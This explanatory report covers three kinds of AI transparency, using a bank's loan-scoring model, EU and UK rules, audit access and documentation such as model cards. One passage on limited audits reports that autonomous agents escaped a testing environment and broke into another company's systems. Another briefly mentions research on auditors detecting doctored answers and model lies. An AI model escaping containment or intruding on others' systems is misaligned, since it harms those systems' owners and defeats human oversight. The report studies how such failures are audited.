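# Process transparency, organisational transparency and explainability in AI

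## What the three kinds of AI transparency are

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means that people with a stake in an AI system can get the information about it that matters to them. These people include the engineers who build the system, the firms that buy it, the regulators who supervise it and the members of the public it affects. They want different information, as an ordinary loan application shows. A woman applies to a bank for a loan, and software scores her application. The score falls below the bank's threshold, so the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

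She may want the reasons for a single output, her low score, such as which facts about her counted against her and what would have had to be different for the bank to lend. She may want to know why anyone trusted the model with her application, including what data its makers trained it on, how they tested it, and whether the tests included people in her position. Or she may suspect that the bank did not make the model, and want to know whose model and data led to the refusal and which company is responsible for a mistake.

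A good answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered. The bank might truthfully tell her that it refused the loan because of her short credit history, yet not know where its software supplier got the training data.

*Explainability* is the capacity to give a person understandable and true reasons for a particular output, such as her score. Both qualities are needed, because a bank could offer a clear reason that had nothing to do with the score, or an accurate printout of model weights that no applicant could read. A general description of how the model works is not enough either, because it does not explain why the bank refused her.

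*Process transparency* is access to information about how organisations designed, built, tested and deployed an AI system. In the bank's case, this includes how the model was made and checked. *Organisational transparency* is disclosure of which organisations supplied the data, models, labour and services in a system, and which of them is responsible for what. Here, it includes whose model and data the bank relied on. Disclosing responsibilities matters because a list of six company names is of little use to the applicant if nobody tells her which of them will look at her complaint.

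### Provider, deployer and affected person

The loan case involves three parties. The *provider*, here the software company, is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The *deployer*, here the bank, is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is both provider and deployer. The *affected person* is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the system's help.

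The terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI systems. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describes providers as developers and deployers as users. "User" is misleading here, because the applicant never uses the system and may never see its name.

*Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the term "data controller" from UK data protection law. The controller has the primary responsibility for ensuring that a system can produce an explanation for the person who receives the decision, even when the controller bought the system from someone else. In the loan case the controller is the bank, so it cannot answer the applicant's question by saying that its supplier is responsible.

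The AI Act applies in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and generally applies from 2 August 2026. A week before that second date, an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect and postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws in Annex I. The legislators cited late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

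The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank's existing scoring model could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) that the postponement left in place the duties on general-purpose models and the transparency duties that generally apply from 2 August 2026.

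### The published distinctions behind the division

The threefold division combines several older distinctions. None of them matches it exactly, and the places where they come apart are instructive.

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, or reasons why people fail to understand a system. A company or state may keep the system secret. People may lack the technical skill to read it. Or the model may be hard even for experts to understand, because its mathematics does not match what Burrell calls "human styles of semantic interpretation". *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) quotes and builds on this phrase.

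The sources of opacity do not correspond one to one with the kinds of transparency. Secrecy, for example, can limit more than organisational transparency, because a company can keep anything secret, including a formula, a test report or the name of a subcontractor. Ostmann and Dorobantu (2021), in *AI in Financial Services*, a report for The Alan Turing Institute, describe a provider that treats the formal representation of its system as a commercial secret. The model might be simple enough for any statistician to read, but a bank using it would still lack the means to explain an output. Because the cause is secrecy, the remedy is a contract term, and analysis cannot fully substitute for it. Deciding how to respond therefore requires both Burrell's list, to identify why information is missing, and the three kinds of transparency, to identify which information is missing.

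Ostmann and Dorobantu's own division comes closer, separating *system logic information* from *process information*. System logic information covers the variables a system relies on, how it turns inputs into outputs, and the conditions under which it would produce a given output. Process information covers everything else about the system's design, development and deployment, from data management and performance tests to governance and staff training. They arrange process information in a matrix of lifecycle phases and levels of information. Either type can be available to people inside the firm that uses the system, people outside it, or both. A bank may, for example, give its risk team a great deal of information and its customers almost none.

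Their category of system logic is broader than explainability. A bank could publish the full list of variables in its scoring model. That would count as information about system logic, but it wouldn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

A second difference concerns the applicant's own data. Ostmann and Dorobantu count the values in her file, such as her recorded income, as process information. They rightly argue that fully understanding a particular decision takes both kinds of information. If someone at the bank typed her income wrongly, checking the recorded figure would reveal the error, but an exact account of how heavily the model weighs income would not. Under the definitions above, her data belongs to explainability, because even a false input is one of the true reasons for the output. An explanation of a score has to include the data that went into it, whichever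 category that data falls under.

In their scheme, process information also covers suppliers. When a firm relies on third parties, its governance information includes the arrangements for holding them to account. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, give the best reason for still treating supplier transparency as a separate kind. They treat the corporate structures behind AI systems as something to be made transparent, alongside models and data. The companies involved depend on one another across several jurisdictions, in ways that conceal who develops a system and who benefits from it. Developers can also obscure the human labour that goes into training and maintaining a system. Public bodies often rely on private technology whose workings the developer regards as a business secret, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.

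A process record does not easily solve this, because each organisation mostly documents its own work. The bank can have an excellent file on how it tested the scoring model, and the software company an equally good one on how it built the model, without either file mentioning the firm that labelled the data. Still, treating suppliers separately is a matter of convenience. It would not be wrong to keep them under process transparency, as Ostmann and Dorobantu do, as long as questions about suppliers were still asked.

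### The ICO's explanation types

The other main source is the UK guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, published in May 2020 by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It is meant to help organisations explain AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect. It separates *process-based* explanations, about the governance of a system across its design and deployment, from *outcome-based* explanations, about what happened in one decision. It also names six types of explanation. The Institute's teaching material, *Transparency and Explainability*, explains all six in detail and divides most of them into a process part and an outcome part.

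The table places the contents of each type under the three kinds of transparency, with the refused applicant as the example.

| ICO explanation type | Explainability | Process transparency | Organisational transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for her score, in plain language | How the team chose a model and a method for extracting reasons from it | – |
| Responsibility | – | Who held which role at each stage | Which outside providers or developers took part; whom to contact for a human review |
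| Data | Which data about her went into the decision, and where it came from | How the team collected, checked and prepared the training data | Who supplied any bought-in data |
| Fairness | Whether a similar applicant of another ethnicity or gender would have had the same result | Steps against bias, and the results of fairness tests | – |
| Safety and performance | – | Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and how the team measured them | – |
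| Impact | – | How the team considered effects on individuals and on society | – |

The six types of explanation cover process transparency thoroughly but organisational transparency only thinly. The responsibility explanation has one condition about outside suppliers. If an organisation procured all or part of the system, it should include information about the providers or developers involved. An organisation could work through all six types conscientiously and produce excellent process records and decent explanations, but only one line about its suppliers.

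"Outcome-based" is also a broader category than "explainability". Under safety and performance, the Institute's material includes an assurance that the system ran reliably, securely and robustly for a specific decision. The applicant may well want this information about her case, but it doesn't explain her score. The Institute calls the responsibility type "entirely process-based" in a strict sense, but also includes in it what a person needs after the decision, such as how to request a human review, how long the review will take and what the reviewer will consider. For someone who wants to contest a refusal, those details may be more useful than the rest of the list.

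When an organisation has to choose, the ICO's summary of the guidance recommends putting rationale and responsibility first in most cases, because explaining a decision usually involves identifying what is happening in the system and who is responsible. The loan applicant would therefore get the reasons for the decision and the name of someone to contact before any account of the training data.

*The basics of explaining AI* describes the ICO's guidance as good practice rather than a statutory code, so its legal force is limited. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025, and the ICO has warned that it may change. In March 2026 the ICO was consulting on new draft guidance about automated decision-making, which follows from the same Act, and its plans for 2026/27 include an AI code of practice. The six types may not keep their present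 names, but the applicant will still have the same questions.

### Other ways to divide the subject

International standards bodies cut the subject up differently. In November 2025 ISO and IEC, which write technical standards for worldwide use, published *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 12792:2025. It is a catalogue of items of information that people might need about an AI system. The ISO/IEC final draft of May 2025 arranges them at four levels:

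- context, meaning the society and environment around the system;
- the system as a whole, including organisational processes, applicability and performance;
- the model, including its technical characteristics and the data behind it;
- the dataset, including its provenance, biases, preparation and maintenance.

These levels sort information by what it describes, which suits someone compiling documents. But the applicant may need information from all three levels to find out whose work lay behind her refusal: the provenance entry for a dataset, the basic information on a model and the organisational processes of the system. No clause heading in the draft specifically covers the reasons for an individual decision.

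*Transparency of What?* divides transparency into four types. *Use transparency* covers what an algorithm is for, *data transparency* the sources, processing and quality of the data, *model transparency* how the model functions, and *decision transparency* the reasons for decisions. Decision transparency is very nearly explainability. Use and data transparency fall mostly under process transparency, while model transparency belongs partly to process transparency and partly to explainability. The scheme has no separate category for suppliers, though asking about the sources of data would identify some of them.

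Other schemes give more weight to the audience. Kashyap Haresamudram, Stefan Larsson and Fredrik Heintz distinguish three levels of transparency: algorithmic (the algorithm itself), interaction (the exchange between the system and its user) and social (the system's place in society). In *Four Facets of AI Transparency*, Larsson and colleagues list explanation, mediation (the words, images and interfaces through which an explanation reaches people), literacy (what the audience can make of it) and the legal trade-offs between openness and secrecy. These facets apply to all three kinds of transparency. Bad wording, for example, is a failure of mediation in both a test report and the reason given for a refusal.

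The labels are unreliable because there are so many schemes. The ICO and the Turing Institute extend "explanation" to cover governance records. AISG's *Transparency and explainability for AI* (2026), from Singapore, treats transparency and explainability as separate concepts, whereas guidelines from the European project PANELFIT make explainability one part of transparency, alongside traceability and communication. PANELFIT's "explainability" also includes the human decisions around a system, such as where to apply it, which are a matter of process under the definitions above. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that even the word "algorithmic" in "algorithmic transparency" is ambiguous, since it might refer to a specific piece of technology or to a quality of the whole system. A supplier's promise of "full transparency" therefore has no definite meaning, and the buyer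 has to ask which of the applicant's three questions the supplier can answer.

None of the three kinds of transparency requires another. Some writers call them "layers", which is misleading if it suggests that explanations depend on process records and process records depend on a list of suppliers. Ostmann and Dorobantu describe methods that alter a system's inputs and measure how the outputs change, without access to the system's formula. A bank could use one to find out what would have got the applicant her loan, without knowing who trained the model or how they tested it. Conversely, a provider can hand over hundreds of pages on the design and testing of a neural network, and still nobody at the bank will be able to say why this applicant scored below the threshold.

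## Deciding who needs which information and how much access to give

The bank in the loan example holds more information about its scoring model than any one person could use. If the bank published everything, the applicant would struggle to find her answer and other customers' records would become public. Somebody therefore has to decide who each piece of information is for before anyone writes a document.

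According to one formula from the philosophy of technology, transparency is always *of* something, *for* an audience and *for* a purpose. On this view, "our model is transparent" is an incomplete claim. A complete one would be that the reasons for a low score are transparent to the applicant so that she can contest the refusal. The information also has to exist, and she has to be able to get it, understand it and use it to answer her question. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. If a bank never tested its model on applicants over 65, it has no results for them to disclose. If it ran the test but put the result in a footnote on page 180, the information exists but is hard to find, which is much easier to fix.

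The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) developed a similar approach with The Alan Turing Institute. It asks why transparency matters in a given case, what information is relevant, who should have it, and when it matters. The firm records the answers in a "transparency matrix", a grid for a single use of AI with types of information along one side and types of people along the other. For each group of people, the firm asks why transparency would matter to them and decides whether that reason justifies giving them each type of information. Considering each group separately is sensible because a reason for withholding information from one may not apply to another. For instance, a competitor could misuse the model's formula, but a regulator is unlikely to.

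### From audience to document

A firm filling in such a grid may be tempted to list only the documents it already has. Starting from people's decisions avoids this, and the procedure then has four steps:

1. List the audiences for one particular use of the system.
2. Write down what each audience has to decide or do.
3. Turn each decision into questions whose answers could change it.
4. Assign each question to a kind of transparency, and name the document that will answer it.

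The table below does this for the bank's scoring model. It adds four audiences to the affected person, the deployer and the regulator. The *operator* is the person who works with the system's output, here a loan officer. (The AI Act uses the word more broadly, to cover providers, deployers and others.) An auditor checks claims about the system, a researcher studies its effects, and the public includes everyone who has to live with its use. One of the documents listed, the *model card*, briefly states a model's purpose, test results and limits in a structured form. Another, the *AI bill of materials*, is a structured list of the models, datasets and software in a system, with the supplier, version and licence of each.

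| Audience | What they have to decide or do | Question | Kind of transparency | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person (the applicant) | Accept the refusal, correct an error or contest it | Why was my score too low, and what would have changed it? | Explainability | Decision letter with reasons |
| | | Who will look at my complaint? | Organisational | Contact details in the same letter |
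| Operator (the loan officer) | Follow the score or question it | What lies behind this score, and does it fit the file? | Explainability | Reasons shown beside the score |
| | | For which applicants is the model unreliable? | Process | Instructions for use |
| Deployer (the bank) | Buy, keep or withdraw the model | How did the software company test it, and on whom? | Process | Model card |
| | | Whose data and software are inside it? | Organisational | AI bill of materials |
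| Auditor | Judge whether the claims about the model are true | Do the reported error rates hold up in a fresh test? | Process | Full test records, with access to the model |
| Regulator | Investigate, or order a change | Which organisation had to prevent this mistake, and what did it do? | Organisational and process | Contracts, technical records, incident reports |
| Researcher | Look for patterns across many decisions | Do wrongful refusals fall mostly on certain groups? | Process | Statistics on outcomes and errors |
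| Public | Support or oppose this use of AI | What is the system for, who runs it and how often is it wrong? | Process and organisational | Public summary |

The second column matters most because asking what someone has to decide limits how much the firm needs to tell them. People can want to know any number of things about a system, and a firm that tries to satisfy all of them will produce a very long document. The same question also helps to find omissions. If the loan officer is supposed to overrule bad scores, but nothing in the last column would help her recognise one, the bank's human check won't work in practice.

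Each audience in a table usually covers several roles or interests. The FCA distinguishes several roles inside a firm, including the system's users, risk and compliance managers, customer service staff and senior managers. A regulator responsible for the bank's financial soundness cares about unpaid loans, while one responsible for its conduct cares about unfair refusals. Even the applicant has two sets of interests, as a customer who was refused a loan and as a citizen with a view on how banks should lend. The table should have a separate row for each difference that changes a decision.

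### What people say they need

The procedure depends on guessing each audience's needs correctly. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 400 people about generative AI tools such as chatbots: 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers (people who work on AI rules or advise on them).

The survey covered 13 features. A user might see six of them on screen: labels showing that AI is involved, plain-language explanations, indications of confidence, limits on what the tool should be used for, source citations, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The other seven concern governance: information on training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmarks, privacy policies, and ways to seek redress.

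For each feature, respondents rated its importance from 1 to 5 and said whether a tool they use has it (yes, no or unsure). To calculate the gap between importance and availability, the researchers rescaled the average rating to run from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage who said yes among those who answered yes or no.

Suppose that 100 people give independent audits an average rating of 4.2, which becomes 80 on a scale where a rating of 1 counts as 0 and a rating of 5 as 100. Thirty of them say that their tool has had an audit, 20 say it hasn't, and 50 don't know. Availability is then 30 out of the 50 who know, or 60%, and the gap is 20 points. If the people who don't know were counted as having no audit, availability would be 30% and the gap 50 points. In the actual survey, 121 people could not say whether independent audits were available, compared with between 10 and 35 for each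 of the on-screen features. The gaps for governance are therefore much less certain, and they are too small if an audit nobody has heard of is no more useful than no audit.

On this measure, end-users had an average gap of about 35 points, compared with 22 or 23 for policymakers and 17 to 19 for builders (the paper's text and charts differ slightly). The three groups rated the features almost equally important, at 82 to 84 points on average, so the difference comes from availability, which was 47% for end-users, 60% for policymakers and 65% for builders. When asked directly, 28% of end-users said that current practice reflects their needs very well, compared with 49% of policymakers and 53% of builders.

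These are reports of what people noticed, and nobody checked the tools themselves. Some of the information that end-users lack probably exists, but they have never found it. Only 32% of them knew of model cards, compared with 76% of builders and 70% of policymakers, and the figures were much the same for system cards, which describe a whole system. A better model card would do little for someone who has never heard of one. Smith and colleagues warn against concluding that firms should cut back on documentation, and they are right, because builders and policymakers do use it. The applicant needs a different document from the one the bank's risk team needs.

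End-users also wanted more than explanations of single answers. In a focus group, one asked about the companies that generate information and keep people's data, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" This question concerns organisational transparency, which the 13 features barely cover. They include a route to redress but not disclosure of which companies supplied a system's parts.

The sample limits what anyone can conclude from the percentages. The team recruited 290 people through Prolific, a platform for paid surveys, and 110 through its own professional networks. The paper is inconsistent about which route supplied most of the builders. About 68% of respondents lived in the United States or South Africa, only 12 lived in countries below the upper-middle-income band, and all spoke English. A more basic limitation for the bank is that every end-user in the survey had chosen to use an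 AI tool. The loan applicant had no such choice, so the survey provides little evidence about affected persons in her position.

### Whether needs belong to roles or to tasks

Smith and colleagues also tested whether priorities change with the situation. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and chose the three most useful features. Each group then considered its own higher-stakes scenario.

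End-users imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, and the share who chose usage limits rose from 12% to 44%. Builders had to pick a model for a new product, and the share who chose at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers used a chatbot to prepare a briefing, and their choices did not shift comparably towards governance features.

The researchers conclude that no single transparency standard can serve everyone, but their scenarios support a narrower claim, because explanations, sources and indications of confidence remained popular in every scenario. This suggests that a common core is possible. The builders' priorities changed more than the policymakers'. The builders had switched from judging an answer to choosing a product, while the policymakers were still judging an answer. With one scenario per group, it is hard to separate the effect of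 the task from that of the stakes, but the pattern counts against giving either group a fixed list of needs.

So the audiences in the table are best read as shorthand for the decisions people have to make. A loan officer needs the information in the operator's row when she assesses applications, but she needs the information in the applicant's row if her own bank turns her down for a mortgage. The bank should also redo the table when it puts the model to a new use. If it starts using the scores to set credit limits for existing customers, those customers will have different things to contest, and the old decision letter won't contain the information they need.

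### Levels of access

Knowing that somebody needs an answer does not settle how widely to share it. Most information about an AI system belongs at one of four levels:

- **Public:** anyone can read it.
- **Shared with customers:** the provider gives it to the organisations that buy the system, usually under a contract.
- **Confidential:** only a regulator or an auditor sees it.
- **Withheld:** nobody outside the organisation sees it.

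The reasons for an individual's score fall outside this scheme, because they should reach the applicant and hardly anybody else.

Someone has to choose what to disclose about an algorithm, when, to whom and on what legal grounds. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people too often treat an algorithm as either disclosed or secret. Information on the same subject can also be given to some audiences in more detail than to others. For example, a bank might publish its model's overall error rates, give an auditor the test records behind them, and keep the source code to itself.

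They propose first disclosing two things that create almost no risk: how decisions are distributed across social groups, and the system's *error profile*, which is the rate of each type of mistake for everyone and for each significant group. For the bank, the mistakes are lending to someone who doesn't repay and refusing someone who would have repaid. Knowing these rates doesn't help an applicant cheat or a rival copy the model. If the rates look bad, or much worse for one group, the bank has to justify them, and if it can't, it has to disclose more.

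The bank never finds out whether the people it refused loans would have repaid, so it can only estimate the second rate. Cofone and Strandburg allow estimates, provided the organisation discloses how it made them. They also suggest that policymakers might ban a deployer from continuing to use an algorithm if it has no error profile at all, even if the designer withheld it. This would give the bank a strong reason to ask for one before buying.

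The confidential level matters most for auditors, who often need material that would be unsafe to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers companies that build the most advanced models, recommends giving auditors at least generous access to query the system, as well as internal records such as incident reports, risk assessments and decision logs. For the most sensitive material, it recommends secure environments where auditors can run tests but can't take anything away.

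Different auditors also need different access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides them into two groups and gives each the minimum access its work requires. General auditors get read-only access to policies, governance documents, and staff and finance records. Technical evaluators can examine the model in a room with no outside network and no way to export data. The precedent is the US Federal Reserve's system for handling confidential information about the banks it supervises.

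How much of a model's internals an auditor needs to see depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was (a proxy for computing power), then measured how well it did at three tasks.

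In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups, and more queries and computing power helped more than a deeper view of the model's internals. In the second, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a query or substituted its answer to another one, and a view of the internals was decisive. In the third, the auditor had to detect lies by large language models. A first look at internal activity made a large difference, while extra data and computing power helped modestly.

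An auditor checking the bank's model for unequal treatment may therefore not need access to its internals if they can run enough queries. Goyal and colleagues suggest that firms and auditors could negotiate, with a firm that won't open its model offering more data instead. But the fairness test used small models with five inputs and artificial data, so the amount of data needed to make up for missing access could be quite different for a real lending model. The bargain also fails where the auditor has reason to distrust the firm, because internal access mattered most for catching doctored answers.

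Outsiders may learn little from a badly limited audit. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Anyone who relies on a confidential review should ask about its terms as well as its findings.

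Other people also still need access when auditors have confidential access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that internal teams know a system's workings best, but that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that never arises in controlled tests. The bank's staff could examine the model for months without learning that applicants with two surnames keep being matched to someone else's credit record. The applicants would find out quickly if they could see which data the bank had used.

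### Reasons for withholding, good and bad

Organisations give several reasons for keeping information back. Most of them are sound in some cases, and all of them can serve as excuses.

Security is a sound reason to withhold details that would help an attacker. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, note that information about how a system functions can help people attack it. Even query access carries risk, since attackers have used it to extract training data and copy models. But these risks come mostly from making information or access public. A firm that refuses an auditor on security grounds has to explain why supervised access in a room without a network connection wouldn't be safe enough.

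Privacy is a good reason not to release the bank's training data, which consists of other people's financial records, but a poor reason for refusing to describe it. The bank can say where the records came from, what period they cover and how many applicants of each age they include, as long as no group is so small that readers could identify its members. The applicant's own privacy cannot justify hiding her file from her. Smith and colleagues add that secrecy about personal data can protect a company's commercial plans for the data, such as advertising or training new models, more than it protects the people concerned.

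The argument for commercial secrecy is that if rivals could copy a system without paying to develop it, nobody would develop one. Cofone and Strandburg accept this for products sold on an open market, but find it weak when a public body has commissioned its own system, because the fee already covers the cost of development. The argument is weaker still for facts that a rival couldn't use, such as how often the system is wrong. A company can also call information a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing. How far trade secrets may limit an individual's right to be given reasons is a separate legal question.

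A related worry is that people will "game" a system once they know how it works. New York City's school officials use this argument, together with trade secrecy, to justify keeping parts of the admissions algorithm from parents. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions:

- the system relies on imperfect stand-ins for what it is supposed to measure;
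- the disclosure concerns something that people can change;
- changing it is worth the cost to them;
- the change improves their result without making them any more deserving of it.

The last condition rules out many supposed examples of gaming. An applicant who starts paying on time after learning that late payments lower her score is not gaming the model, because she has become a better borrower. If the model gave extra points to people who apply from an expensive phone, borrowing one to apply would be gaming. The bank could keep that factor confidential and disclose the rest, but it might be better to stop using it.

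Cofone and Strandburg also offer a way to spot insincere claims about gaming. They treat organisations that make decisions as agents of the public, which act on the public's behalf but may put their own interests first. Gaming leads to undeserved approvals. If a bank refuses disclosure for fear of gaming, but its model already approves many people who fail to repay, the bank is objecting to a kind of mistake it otherwise tolerates. This doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a good reason for a regulator to look further.

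The remaining reason is that too much disclosure can overwhelm people and lower their trust, though Mei and colleagues observe that too little leaves them unsatisfied. Overload is an acute problem in *multi-agent systems*, in which several AI programs pass work to one another and leave a long trail of messages. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people who build such systems at a large technology organisation. One developer wanted to know at every moment what information each agent had, since a mistake could enter at any point. Others thought users would be better served by a short account of what the system is for and what it can't do.

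Naik and colleagues point out that the developer's full trail would confuse most users, while a summary written for users may leave out what an auditor needs to reconstruct a failure. Developers can address both problems by keeping the full record and writing the summary from it, so that anyone entitled to more detail can trace a statement back to its source. They have to start keeping that record early because they can't recreate missing logs later, but the interviews suggest that they often don't. One participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. Another described the catch-22 in the paper's title, in which transparency is essential for long-term trust but early customers first want proof that the product works.

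Thirteen people with one employer can't represent the industry, and they described users from a builder's point of view. The end-users surveyed by Smith and colleagues rated all 13 features as important, including the governance features that a short summary would probably omit. Firms should therefore test the claim that users only want something simple before relying on it. The claim is also convenient for firms because it justifies saying less. An organisation can also hide information by disclosing too much, as when it answers an awkward request with hundreds of reams of printed records and leaves the reader to find the one page that matters.

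### When seeing does not bring the power to change anything

Even if the bank gives the applicant true and readable reasons for her refusal, she may still be unable to do anything about it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) use problems of this kind to argue against the ideal of transparency in general. They write that the usual argument for transparency assumes that seeing leads to knowing, and knowing leads to control. They list ten limitations that prevent these steps from following.

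Some limits of transparency concern what people can learn from access to a system. Google engineers had complete access to a photo-labelling system that tagged Black people as gorillas, but still could not say exactly where the fault lay. If a system keeps changing, any description of it will soon be out of date. Much of what matters also lies in how people, institutions and software work together, which nobody can discover by examining the software alone.

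Ananny and Crawford's strongest point is that exposure changes behaviour only if the exposed organisation has something to fear from it. They give the example of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, which have so far withstood calls for transparency. If bad practices continue after everyone knows about them, the public may become more cynical. Disclosure also shifts work onto individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and act on it, often alone. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) similarly argue in *Transparent to whom?* that algorithms cannot be held to account without a critical audience.

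Ananny and Crawford accept that access to a system's code may be necessary for accountability, but argue that it isn't enough. The natural response is to tie each disclosure to a right or a duty, so that someone can act on it. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) develop a version of this for public services in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. They call transparency meaningful when an organisation can produce it, it connects with people's lives, and it helps make action possible.

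One of their examples shows that the action need not come from the law. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, gave its workers no way to share information about the people who hired them. Outsiders built a site called Turkopticon where workers could report on those employers, which let them warn one another about bad ones and press as a group for better jobs. The information was useful because it reached a group of people who could use it to refuse work. A loan applicant acting alone has no such group, which is one reason to include researchers and consumer organisations among the audiences.

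Applying the reply to the bank's table means adding a column for what each reader can do with the answer. Along with reasons, the applicant should get the right to have a person reconsider the decision. The loan officer needs the authority to set a score aside, and the bank needs a contract that lets it stop using the model if the test results turn out to be false. Cofone and Strandburg's proposal suits the regulator well, because the bank would have to justify itself or disclose more if the error profile were bad.

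The reply doesn't fully answer Ananny and Crawford. A right to human review does little good if the reviewer always agrees with the model, and a regulator with few staff may never read the information it receives. The column will also have gaps. Members of the public can complain, vote or take their money elsewhere, but they usually have no right to make a private bank change its scoring model, however clearly the bank describes it.

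## Documenting how a system was designed, built and tested

Several documents in the bank's table, such as the model card and the full test records, depend on facts that are easy to lose. An engineer who deletes incomplete loan files in March can explain her decision in April, but a year later she may work somewhere else. Anyone who later wants to know how a system was made therefore has to rely largely on what people wrote down while they were making it.

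### The process matrix

Ostmann and Dorobantu's matrix in *AI in Financial Services* helps identify what there is to record about a system. Its columns are nine phases of the system's life. Five belong to design and development: defining the business problem, specifying requirements, acquiring and preparing data, building the system, and checking that it meets the requirements. The other four belong to deployment: integrating the system into the business, operating it, monitoring it, and updating or retiring it.

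The rows list four levels of information, from the most concrete to the most abstract. *Substantive information* is the content of the work, such as a summary of a dataset or the result of a test. *Procedural information* covers how people did the work, and *governance information* covers who was accountable for it and who supervised them. The last level is adherence to norms and standards.

Ostmann and Dorobantu leave the 36 cells empty and say their framework isn't a guide to putting transparency into practice. The table below uses invented entries to fill in the data phase for the bank's scoring model.

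| Level | Entry for the training data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 600,000 loans that three lenders granted between 2015 and 2021; 3% of the borrowers were self-employed | What is in the data? |
| Procedural | The software company deleted every file without a full year of payslips, about 70,000 in all | How did the data come to look like this? |
| Governance | The head of data science approved the deletion; the risk committee did not review it | Who decided, and who could have objected? |
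| Norms and standards | The company assessed the risks to the borrowers' privacy and followed its own data-quality standard; no outside body checked either | Which rules did the company follow, and on whose word? |

If the bank's risk team had only the substantive entry, it might conclude that few self-employed people take out loans. With the procedural entry, it can see that the company probably deleted most of their records, because self-employed people don't usually have payslips. The model may be unreliable for these applicants, and the bank can ask for it to be tested on them. The governance entry shows that nobody responsible for risk looked at the deletion, so the bank might wonder what else the committee didn't see.

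The entry on standards adds the least here, because the company vouches for itself. Declarations of this kind were generally self-certified in 2021, when Ostmann and Dorobantu suggested that independent certification might earn more trust in some contexts.

The phases don't have to happen in order. A team may discover during testing that its data is poor, get more, and then change the requirements. The cells also stay the same when another organisation does the work. If the software company prepared the data, the bank still needs all four entries, but it has to get them from the company.

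### Six documents and when to write them

The matrix is useful for finding gaps, but readers need documents. A provider can cover most of the cells with six documents, written at different times for different readers.

Product managers and engineers write the *requirements document* before they build anything, preferably with some of the people who will use the system. It sets out what the system is for, which uses are out of bounds, and how well it has to perform. For the scoring model, it might require that the model refuse at most 8% of the applicants who would have repaid, and that this rate be no more than two percentage points above the average for any age group. The document's main readers are the people who will later test the system, who could call almost any result a success if the thresholds weren't fixed in advance.

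A *datasheet* describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets*, taking the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with specification sheets. The people who collect and prepare the data write the datasheet as they work, explaining why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Its first readers are engineers deciding whether to train a model on the data. The datasheet should record the deletion of the 70,000 files and the reason for it.

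The *test record* is the fullest of the six. Testers write it during each test, and it should include the exact version of the model, the test data, the procedure, the measures, the results for each group, the date and the names of the people responsible, so that someone else can repeat the test. It should also include failed tests. If a team ran nine versions of a fairness test and kept only the one that the model passed, the record would be accurate but would badly mislead an auditor.

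A *model card* condenses all this for people who are deciding whether to use the model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their template covers the model's basic details, intended use, training and test data, ethical considerations and caveats. It also covers factors that might affect the model's performance, such as the age of the people it assesses, and the results broken down by those factors. The developers write the card shortly before release. Every figure in it should come from a test record, so that readers who doubt the figure can ask for the record.

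A *system card* covers the whole product that people encounter, including the software, rules and human checks around the model. Whoever assembles the product writes the card after testing the parts together and before release. In the loan case, this could well be the bank, because it chose the threshold for refusal and decided which borderline cases go to a loan officer. A good score can still lead to bad decisions if the threshold is wrong. The companies that build the most advanced models use system cards mainly to report on dangerous abilities and safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. For an *agent*, a system that takes actions on its own, the card also needs to list the tools the agent can use and the approvals it requires, because a model poses more risk when it can send an email and pay the attached invoice than when it can only draft the email.

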